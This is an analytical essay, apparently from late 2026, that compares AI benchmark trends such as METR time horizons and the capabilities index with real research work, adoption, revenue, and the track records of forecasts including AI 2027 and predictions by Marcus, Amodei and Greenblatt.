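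Naam estimates the expected horizon by extending the roughly straight line that relates the index to the logarithm of METR's horizon to models that METR has not measured reliably. Todd made the same kind of estimate in the spring, using Anthropic's index, and predicted an 80% horizon of about six hours for Claude Mythos. Naam's estimate from the industry's best scores on 1 September is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate of OpenAI's internal horizon, which is therefore about 12 minutes, and 177 times his estimate of Google's, which is about 9 minutes.

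OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of the 12-minute figure. On METR's curve, the odds of success are (h/t)^a, where h is the 50% horizon, t is the length of the task and a is the slope. This check uses 2.8 hours as the typical task length in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale). In March, the odds were 0.30 for the shorter group and 0.15 for the longer one. Doubling the length halved the odds, so a was 1. In October, the odds were 0.85 and 0.54, which makes a about 0.66. The 50% horizon for each month can be calculated from these numbers.

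| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so his estimate of the level is sound. The table also shows why he finds the gap growing. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart imply, and the bottom row shows similarly slow growth since March. On METR's trend, the 80% horizon doubles every 5.2 months, so it would reach about two and a half times its starting length in seven months. OpenAI's grew by less than a third in that time.

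At a 50% success rate, the same records show OpenAI's internal horizon growing by a factor of 2.6 in seven months. Over the same period, METR's 50% trend between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 would have produced a factor of 3, and the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November would have produced nearly 4. By this measure, progress on real tasks is fast, though a little slower than on METR's tasks. Naam's conclusion that improvement is much slower than forecast holds only at the stricter success threshold.

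The 50% horizon is also less sensitive to small changes in the data than the 80% horizon, at least when both are estimated from these two groups of tasks. Both groups had success rates below 50%, so estimating the 80% horizon requires extrapolating well beyond the data. Shifting October's two rates by one percentage point each, in opposite directions, gives an 80% horizon anywhere from 9 to 25 minutes, while the 50% horizon stays between about 2 and 2.4 hours. Data on shorter tasks would make the 80% estimate more reliable.

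### Three objections to Naam's figures

After publishing the essay, Naam added responses to three objections: the ECI may be the wrong index, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in his data, and some of the tasks may be impossible. Readers can test each objection with public numbers.

The objection to the index is strongest against his largest ratios. METR put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at 63 minutes in February. To reach 26.7 hours by 1 September, the horizon would have had to double every six weeks, much faster than any trend METR has measured. Extending METR's own 80% trend from February gives about 2.6 hours, or 3.9 hours with the faster doubling time from November. With an internal horizon of 12 minutes, the ratio is then between 13 and 20 instead of 133, which is still a large gap. Using the index, which includes a lot of difficult mathematics, seems to have lengthened the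 expected horizon. But replacing Astra's overall score with its software engineering score, which is two points lower, would shorten its expected horizon by only about a quarter, so the larger problem is extending the line so far past the models METR has measured.

Naam has almost no data from Anthropic, which he criticises for publishing less than OpenAI. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so its agents could be better than OpenAI's at real research too. To close the gap, they would have to be better by a factor of 33, which is five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at METR's November pace. In public scores, Claude Fable 5.2 led Astra by five index points, which corresponds to one doubling, and an unreleased model might add one or two more. A lead of that size could explain part of the gap, and it could certainly make Anthropic's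 trend steeper than OpenAI's, but it is too small to support the view that METR's horizons describe ordinary research.

The strongest objection to the claim that the gap is growing is that some tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for something that can't be done, or describe it so badly that no one could guess what would count as success. If a fifth of all tasks are impossible in this sense, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80%. The next table shows the same calculation with an assumed share of impossible tasks removed from both months.

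| Share of tasks assumed impossible | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the 80% time horizon would grow nearly as fast as METR's. The true share is unknown. In OpenAI's earlier records, agents succeeded at 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes, so at most 14% of those tasks can have been impossible, though longer tasks can go wrong in more ways. The same assumption of a fifth changes the level less than the trend. It would lower Naam's ratio from 33 to about 12.

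The comparison lacks a human success rate. If OpenAI gave a sample of the same requests to human engineers, with the same instructions and no chance to ask questions, their failure rate would show how much of the shortfall is due to the tasks.

### What the gap means

Gaps of this size between kinds of work are common. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models process images poorly. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR's chart is therefore accurate for the tasks it covers, but Naam's evidence counts against treating it as a measure of work in general.

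Epoch AI similarly asked why people still write their own emails, which rarely take an hour, if models can do most hour-long tasks. Some people may be underusing AI, but Epoch AI thinks three other reasons matter more: horizons differ greatly between fields, they shrink when the work has to be reliable, and real tasks come in bundles that are hard to separate. Lee adds that goals at work often change along the way and that people may disagree about whether a finished job is any good. Marcus objects that tests limited to jobs of a day or two favour AI, because a software engineer may be responsible for a project lasting months or years.

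The gap can also be expressed as a delay. METR's 80% trend passed 12 minutes around the beginning of 2025, so unaided research work at OpenAI in October 2026 was nearly two years behind the trend. If the ratio between the two horizons stays constant, so does the delay, and real work improves at the same pace as the tests. A forecaster who ignored the gap would then predict the automation of research about two years too early but would be right about the pace of progress. If Naam is right that the ratio is growing, the delay is growing too.

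### When a success rate below half is useful

An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time. Suppose that explaining a task to the agent and checking the result takes a fraction r of the time the researcher would need to do the task alone. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch, the expected time, as a fraction of the time needed alone, is r + (1 − p). The agent therefore saves time on average whenever p is greater than r.

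| Success rate | Time needed if r is 20% | Time needed if r is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (two to four hours, March) | 97% | 117% |
| 46% (two to four hours, October) | 74% | 94% |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 41% | 61% |

When their work was quick to check, agents went from nearly useless on these tasks in March to saving a quarter of the time in October. They went from slowing the work down to helping slightly when checking took a long time. A steady rise in success rates can therefore lead to a sudden rise in use, as more and more tasks become worth delegating.

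Use of AI agents at OpenAI rose quickly. In October, the median researcher's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, about eleven times as much as in May. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's use would have cost more than $600 a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. For the heaviest tenth of users, the October figure was at least $23,000. These prices overstate what the work costs OpenAI. OpenAI also sells agents, so it has good reason to encourage its staff to use them.

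Other signs that researchers are using AI are harder to dismiss. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were posting less often in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help. One team had stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with their experiments. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the supply of compute had also grown.

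OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep its agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Under the growth model's assumption that labour supplies a third of research effort and compute two-thirds, losing 40% of the staff would cut effort by 16%, and losing 30% of the compute would cut it by 21%. The answers imply that agents raise research effort by roughly 20% to 25%, and their agreement is encouraging. But the choice was hypothetical, and the result is well below the effect METR inferred at Anthropic. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin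 ayuda humana* (2026).

People still supply nearly all the ideas. Researchers credited every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra to humans. Researchers who worked on pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with important insights. Staff also complained that agents lack research taste and that their work can look finished but contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

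OpenAI's models have improved much more slowly than its use of agents has grown. They have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the capabilities index, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 for the whole industry since late 2024. TechRadar points out that the two indices combine different benchmarks, so even this small difference may mean nothing. A skeptic can reasonably conclude that elevenfold growth in agent use has so far produced little visible progress. But in May, agents did only half a day of work per researcher each calendar day, and a new model takes months to train, so most of the effect of October's agents would have to show up in models from 2027.

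### METR's trial of experienced programmers

The best-designed study of AI's effect on real work surprised everyone involved. In the spring of 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects. As Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes, the developers chose 246 tasks of an hour or two from their own to-do lists and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers worked as usual and recorded their screens.

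The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% more productive. The trial is the main reason to distrust surveys in which staff estimate their own speed-up, including the one in which Anthropic's employees reported twelvefold gains.

METR checked many other explanations for the slowdown. The slowdown didn't fade as the novelty wore off, as it might have if developers had been working harder on the tasks without AI to beat the machine. Developers left only 13 tasks unfinished, split evenly between those with AI and those without. Screen recordings gave much the same times as the developers' own reports. The developers may have overused AI, since those who said they were using it as they normally would lost less time than the rest, though they didn't save any.

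The result conflicts less with METR's time horizons than it seems to. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the latter had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. On tasks of one to two hours, a model with that horizon fails more often than it succeeds, even with clear instructions. The developers also knew their projects very well and could do the work quickly themselves, which makes r large in the formula above. With r at 60% and a success rate of 40%, AI would lengthen a task by 20%.

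A single trial measures the effect of AI at one moment, so it can't show whether progress is speeding up. That would require running the same trial every year with new models. Repeating it will be difficult because the developers who gain most from AI, such as a research team that would give up 40% of its colleagues to keep its agents, will be the least willing to join a trial that could randomly bar them from using it. If they stay out, or hold back the tasks where AI helps most, the trial will underestimate the benefit.

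Counting the code that developers write avoids this problem but introduces a worse one, because it can make slower work look more productive. In METR's trial, developers with AI added 47% more lines of code for tasks of the same expected size but took longer to finish. METR warns that line counts vary so much that the 47% may mean little, which is another reason not to rely on them.

### Revenue as a benchmark

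Todd prefers revenue to any test score because it is hard to fake. Customers pay only if AI does something useful, and fierce competition usually keeps the price below what the work is worth. In spring 2026, he calculated that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026, which means that the growth rate itself was rising.

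But he points out that total revenue can accelerate even if no single company's revenue does. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. In the next table, two imaginary companies grow at constant rates in this range.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company growing 3.5-fold | 90 | 315 | 1,103 | 3,859 |
| Company growing 10-fold | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
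| Total | 100 | 415 | 2,103 | 13,859 |
| Growth of the total | | 4.2 times | 5.1 times | 6.6 times |

The total speeds up because the faster company makes up more of it each year. Once that company dominates, the total can't grow more than tenfold a year unless one of the two speeds up. Todd therefore thinks the real test will come after Anthropic overtakes OpenAI. If Anthropic keeps growing tenfold a year, the whole industry's revenue will have moved to a faster trend. If Anthropic was mainly taking OpenAI's customers, its growth should fall towards OpenAI's.

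Annualizing growth from a short period can also exaggerate it. Todd's figure of 81-fold annual growth in Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 extrapolates one quarter's tripling to a full year. He doubts this rate can last because there isn't enough compute to serve that many customers. OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, no faster than before.

Unlike capability, revenue has a standard unit, but it measures how much of a model's ability people have found a use for. If coding agents become reliable enough for companies to buy, sales can jump even while ability rises smoothly. Revenue can also hold steady while progress accelerates if developers have no chips to spare for new customers. Revenue is good evidence that AI is useful, but it can't reliably show small changes in the pace of research.

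Surveys of firms are an even less direct measure of AI's capability. When they measure the share of firms that use AI, a company where one department summarises its emails counts the same as one that has reorganised its work around AI agents. That share can't pass 100%, so its growth must eventually slow however fast AI improves, as happens with benchmark scores. Asking whether AI has affected profit is a stricter test, but a firm can gain a great deal from AI and see no extra profit because its competitors have gained as much and prices have fallen. Both kinds of survey help in judging how far AI has changed the economy, which is a different question from whether its abilities are improving faster.

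### Markets, insiders and the lag in adoption

The commentator Richard Hanania thinks the dispute centres on which evidence people use. He says people who think AI is a normal technology look at market indicators, while those who expect it to bring unlimited prosperity or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. One critic objected that METR's horizons, the ECI and a set of research tasks called RE-Bench all show rapid exponential growth. Hanania replied that graphs of this kind can mislead, citing an article by Naam.

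Markets have an advantage over insiders because a buyer who overestimates AI loses money. But market evidence doesn't clearly support the skeptics. Todd also trusts markets more than tests, and he found signs of acceleration in them. Investors who valued Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars evidently expect AI to do far more than it does now. Hanania's post carries an advertisement from its sponsor, Mechanize, offering software engineers $300,000 to $400,000 a year plus bonuses. Such pay suggests that AI has not made good programmers redundant, but it is also consistent with AI making each of them more valuable.

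Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption is the slow step explains why economic data might show little change even if the test results are accurate. Suppose developers take one year to produce a new ability and a firm then needs five years to reorganise around it, for a total of six years. If AI research becomes twice as fast, the total falls only to five and a half years. On this view, even a true doubling in the pace of AI progress would hardly show in the economy for years, and people who expect sudden change have misjudged which step is slowest.

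Optimists use the same lag to defend the tests. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours rapid economic growth, argues that a new record on METR's chart won't by itself persuade American companies to hand control to AI. If firms are merely cautious, slow adoption isn't evidence of what models can or can't do. This is plausible, but the same argument could be used to explain away any shortage of economic results, so it needs testing in a place where nobody is cautious about using AI.

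Little slows the adoption of AI at OpenAI's research organisation. Its staff get new models before anyone else, spend heavily on them and work for a company that wants research automated. If slow adoption explained most of the gap between tests and real work, the gap should nearly disappear there. But agents working on their own complete less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The shortfall must come mostly from the agents or the tasks, which supports Naam's view.

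Narayanan and Kapoor's experiment with unpublished papers avoided the adoption problem because agents ran the whole project. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that both agents finished with hours left and less than half of their model budget spent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. The agents' own reviews had found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents added caveats to their papers instead of changing course. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, so the rejections are somewhat weaker evidence. But the logs show failures of judgment that more time for adoption wouldn't fix.

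OpenAI's records also suggest that adoption doesn't have to be slow. Its researchers increased their use of agents elevenfold in five months, without waiting for the agents to be perfectly reliable. Most workplaces won't adopt agents that fast, because they have more rules, less money for agents and jobs whose results are harder to check. Programmers at other companies may adopt them almost as quickly, and their output would be the best place outside the AI laboratories to look for a change in the pace of work.

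## Checking the earlier predictions of both sides

For more than a decade, people have predicted that AI was about to stall or take off, and many of their dates have now passed. Predictions of a plateau failed quickly, mostly because forecasters mistook the weakness of one method for the end of progress. People who predicted a take-off were usually right about the direction but expected it too early. In 2026, several careful forecasters seem to have made the opposite mistake and expected progress to be slower than it was.

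### How to score a prediction

Scoring a prediction requires the exact claim, its deadline and a way to measure the result. It also requires a baseline, which is the forecast from extending the existing trend. If a quantity has doubled every seven months for years, predicting another doubling in seven months shows no special insight.

Forecasts stated as probabilities need a different kind of score. Before 2025 began, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. *2025 in AI predictions*, a post that reviews such forecasts individually, marks it false. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. McLau's penalty is 0.6², or 0.36, while a 5% forecast would have received 0.0025.

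But OpenAI's system produced its Navier–Stokes proof about eight months after McLau's deadline. Anyone who said 5% because they thought such a proof was decades away has the better score for 2025, even though they were further from the truth about the timing. Recording how late an event came, as well as whether it met the deadline, would show this difference.

### Marcus's wall

Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022) is more cautious than its title. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and are "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He cited research on models larger than GPT-3, in which scaling had started to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He gave no date or measure, so strictly speaking nobody can score the claim.

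The baseline in 2022 was the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, which predicted continued smooth improvement. In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Marcus warned that such laws are only observations and might stop holding. The scaling law was more accurate over the next few years, and Marcus's forecast of a wall was wrong about the pace of progress. GPT-4 arrived a year after the essay, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen from about 119 in the month the essay appeared to 174 in November 2026.

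Some of his other points have held up. He objected that better word prediction was not the same as understanding, and that unreliable systems are unsuitable where mistakes have serious consequences. The large gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons suggests that reliability is still a problem. He also argued for hybrid systems that combine deep learning with the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules, as in ordinary software. Today's agents write and run programs, and mathematicians trust AI's longest proofs because Lean, a purely symbolic system, has checked them. But the symbolic part is usually a tool the model uses, and the model can sometimes do without it. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes how an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry in May 2026 by reasoning in ordinary text, without mathematical software.

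Marcus had also written in an earlier paper, *Deep Learning*, that the method "may well be approaching a wall", and added that he had anticipated this in 2012. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he said the 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do any mental task people can. That claim concerns the method's limit, and no result since 2022 has refuted it. The essay makes this claim as well as the one about a wall, and readers who took the headline as a forecast for the next few years were misled.

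### The disappointing models of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that OpenAI and its rivals were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from larger pre-training runs. The reports were right about pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model without the new reasoning training, came out the following February and scored 137.6 on the index. That was 11 points more than GPT-4 had scored almost two years earlier, a gain of less than 6 points a year. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model released a month before GPT-4.5, scored 140. A year later, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, still guessed that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's, though with very wide uncertainty.

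The index rose by about 15 points in the year after the 2024 reports, contrary to the conclusion that AI as a whole was levelling off. The first reasoning models had come out two months before the reports. Pre-training may also have been able to produce further gains. If it explains the jump with Claude Mythos, as Wiblin also thinks, the reports described a temporary slowdown in one method.

GPT-5 met a similar reception in August 2025. Wiblin recalls that it was exactly on the existing trend but that the public saw it as "a massive flop". Its name invited comparison with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but users had already received most of the gain through earlier releases. GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4, and 18 of those points had come with o3 in April. The last 6 came in less than four months, slightly faster than the trend.

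The pessimism lasted into the autumn. In October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying the newest coding agents, he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." Wiblin had spent those months preparing an explanation of why experts had become more pessimistic, and the mood reversed as he was finishing it. A single release is poor evidence for either side, but at the time, *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* complained that one prominent person who had declared AGI far off had so far offered no evidence except GPT-5.

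### AI 2027 and its grades

The best-documented forecast of fast progress is AI 2027, published in April 2025. In its dated, quantitative scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The dates were not meant quite literally. Co-author Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's summary, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

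In 2021, Kokotajlo described what he expected from the next five years, and according to the same summary, most of it came true. In two of the errors it lists, he predicted events too late. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with what happened in its first year.

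| Measure | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of METR's 80% time horizon | 1 (the scenario's pace) | 1.04, or 0.66 |

The time horizon prediction has two grades because the graph originally published with it contained an error. Actual progress matched the slower trajectory produced by the model behind the scenario, but was a third slower than the graph showed.

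The authors judge that, overall, the measurable quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they get by averaging over categories. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but 7 of them concern compute, which grew mostly as predicted. Averaging over categories is sensible because the authors were much less sure what compute would achieve than how much of it there would be.

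The grade is also harsher than it looks in two places. Because of the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified, a model that hadn't seen the answers may have been unable to score 85%. The scenario also did badly on how much AI speeds up research, which the authors attribute mainly to a bad starting estimate. They wrote before METR's trial of experienced programmers came out, and assumed that AI was already helping more than it was.

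At 65% of the scenario's pace, its events from 2025 to the start of 2027 would take 37 months instead of 24, so the take-off would start around the end of 2027. The authors moved that date to mid-2028 to allow for slower growth in compute and staff. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By November, they thought that AI's own contribution to the pace was five months ahead of the scenario, if METR was right about Anthropic.

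The predictions for the end of 2026 will be equally mixed in accuracy. The scenario predicts that the leading company will earn $55 billion a year, and Anthropic had already reached an annualised $47 billion in May. It also predicts that the company will be worth $2.5 trillion, but Anthropic went public in November at a little over $1 trillion. The least accurate prediction will probably be the time horizon. The model behind the scenario puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours. METR measured about one hour for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and doubling every 3.6 months would bring that to only about eight hours by December. Naam makes the same criticism using OpenAI's internal records, which imply a much shorter horizon still.

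### Forecasts from the companies

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. He didn't specify whose code he meant. Even at Anthropic, where one would expect the highest share, Claude was writing about 80% in the middle of 2026, according to Wiblin's account of the company's figures. Amodei was right that AI would soon write most of the code at such a company, but the share was still below 90% more than half a year after his first deadline. Even if the prediction had come true, we would have learned little about productivity, since writing code is only part of a programmer's job.

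Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates the prediction mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge.

Anthropic made a more precise forecast. As Redwood Research points out, the company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its definition includes intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Jack Clark repeated the forecast that August, saying the first such system would be "buildable" by the end of 2026. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* argued that this was far too soon. Anthropic can now make a good case for its forecast in mathematics. In most other disciplines, AI has produced no result comparable to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and it still performs poorly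 at some much simpler tasks. For example, Wiblin describes how an AI manager at a Stockholm café ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them.

### What a crowd of forecasters got right

Bold forecasts attract the most attention, so well-known individual forecasts are a biased sample. A survey run by the AI Digest avoids this problem because all 421 participants answered the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. Most participants worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

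| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human baseline 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55–72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2–24% | 40% | 41% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

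Two rows have a range in the first column because OpenAI announced o3 during the survey. This group of enthusiasts forecast the test results well but underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey's outdated starting figure for revenue explains only part of the error. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold from the true figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Tripling that figure would have given only $19 billion.

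Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later were about equally accurate. A good record over one year is therefore weak evidence of who is right about the next ten. People can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter, as Naam and Kokotajlo do.

### Forecasters who were too slow

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought at the start of 2025 that AI might reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August, but it reached a little over two. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he calculated that the horizon had doubled every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024, but he thought the faster pace might reflect a single jump with o3. He expected the horizon to double every 170 days from then on. He also cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research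 by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

His new trend put the horizon at two working weeks around the start of 2028. Extended backwards, it gives about five hours for February 2026, when METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. That measurement was too uncertain to refute this trend on its own, but the doubling time METR reported in November, about 110 days, is much shorter than his 170 days. Models reached an eight-hour horizon about six months after August 2025, the date he had given up on.

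Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt also expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, compared with the factor of 1.7 implied by METR's guess about Anthropic. Within two years, Greenblatt, a well-informed forecaster, overestimated the pace of progress and then probably underestimated it.

Cotra made her forecast in January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours to allow for a faster trend, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 arrived a few weeks later and solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours on at least some attempts. In March, she raised her forecast to over 100 hours.

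Her choice of trend caused most of the difference. Doubling every four months from five hours gives 40 hours after a year, the top of her original range. The January forecast may not have been too low, despite her revision, because METR's June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11 to 270 hours and could support either forecast.

AI 2027's forecast dates have moved in both directions. In January 2026, newspapers reported that the dates had moved later. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo now expected AI to code on its own in the early 2030s. The dates then moved earlier again. The next table gives the median forecasts for an "automated coder", which the forecasts define as an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

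| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives METR's new task set and strong new models as reasons for the first move. Another reason was that Kokotajlo, after seeing Opus 4.6, lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

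Even the August forecasts predicted a smaller speedup than METR then reported. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the most aggressive of their models had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. If METR's guess is right, the models were badly wrong, but if AI's true contribution at Anthropic is nearer 1.2, they did reasonably well and the November revision was an overreaction.

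The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of forecasting on general questions). In 2026 it said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

### Why current forecasts differ by decades

At the end of 2026, the published medians for AI that rivals people range from 2027 to 2050.

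| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | spring 2026 | AGI | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | spring 2026 | AGI | 2050 |

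Much of the spread in the predictions comes from their definitions. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It needn't be able to practise law or teach. To count as AGI under the institute's definition, an AI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel must agree that it does. Even Lifland and colleagues give only a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

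The forecasts also depend on different conditions. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, although they urge an industry-wide pause. The institute's medians apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gives an 80% chance. Its median of 2050 for AGI therefore implies about a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by that year, and the median without the condition would be later.

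Even with identical definitions and conditions, the forecasters would disagree, because they trust different evidence. Lifland and colleagues were influenced most by METR's assessment of Anthropic, which came out months after the other forecasts in the table. They tried several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. These methods draw heavily on the same few months at one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI's research, which had richer published data, supported critics who doubt a runaway explosion.

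Skeptics often give more weight to their own use of AI. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* cites chatbots that fail to account for the fact that an event in 2025 can't have caused one in 2024, and describes each new model as a moderate improvement. Such mistakes are good evidence of unreliability, but they show little about the pace of progress unless someone counts them the same way every year.

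Wiblin lists four open questions behind the disagreement, none of which concerns the present pace of progress. The first two are how many different skills AI needs before it can improve itself without help, and whether current training can produce the ones it lacks, such as original insight. The other two are how far training on verifiable tasks improves performance on other tasks, and how much automated research would achieve with limited compute. In 2026 he moved his own forecast dates about a year earlier, but he still thinks a slower path into the mid-2030s is quite possible.

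A single median also makes people look more certain than they are. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. That range covered more years than the gap between the table's first and last rows. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. This is close to the AI Futures position in practice, though it puts his median after 2027.

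### The typical error on each side

Skeptics who predicted a plateau relied on signs that turned out to mean little, such as a model's foolish mistakes, one disappointing release, or falling returns from the prevailing method. Each time, developers already had another method or soon found one. Optimists have predicted test scores well and have even underestimated revenue. They have been wrong mainly about how far passing a test is from doing a whole job, as in Amodei's prediction about the share of code AI would write and AI 2027's prediction about working weeks.

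Forecasters of all kinds also react too strongly to recent months. Kokotajlo's median moved forward by two years between January and August 2026, while the public index kept rising on much the same trend. Some of that movement came from better data, but a swing this large probably reflects too much weight on the latest release. Lifland and colleagues published their November revision five days after METR's report and warned that the modelling might contain mistakes, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

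This record doesn't settle what happens next. The false alarms of 2012 and 2022 would have looked the same even if deep learning has a limit. Musk's and McLau's failed forecasts for 2025 are equally weak evidence against a take-off in 2027, because a forecaster can choose the wrong year for an event that is still coming. The record is more useful for judging arguments. Disappointment with the latest model has been a poor reason to expect a plateau, and passing a test has been a poor reason to expect AI to take over the related job within a year.
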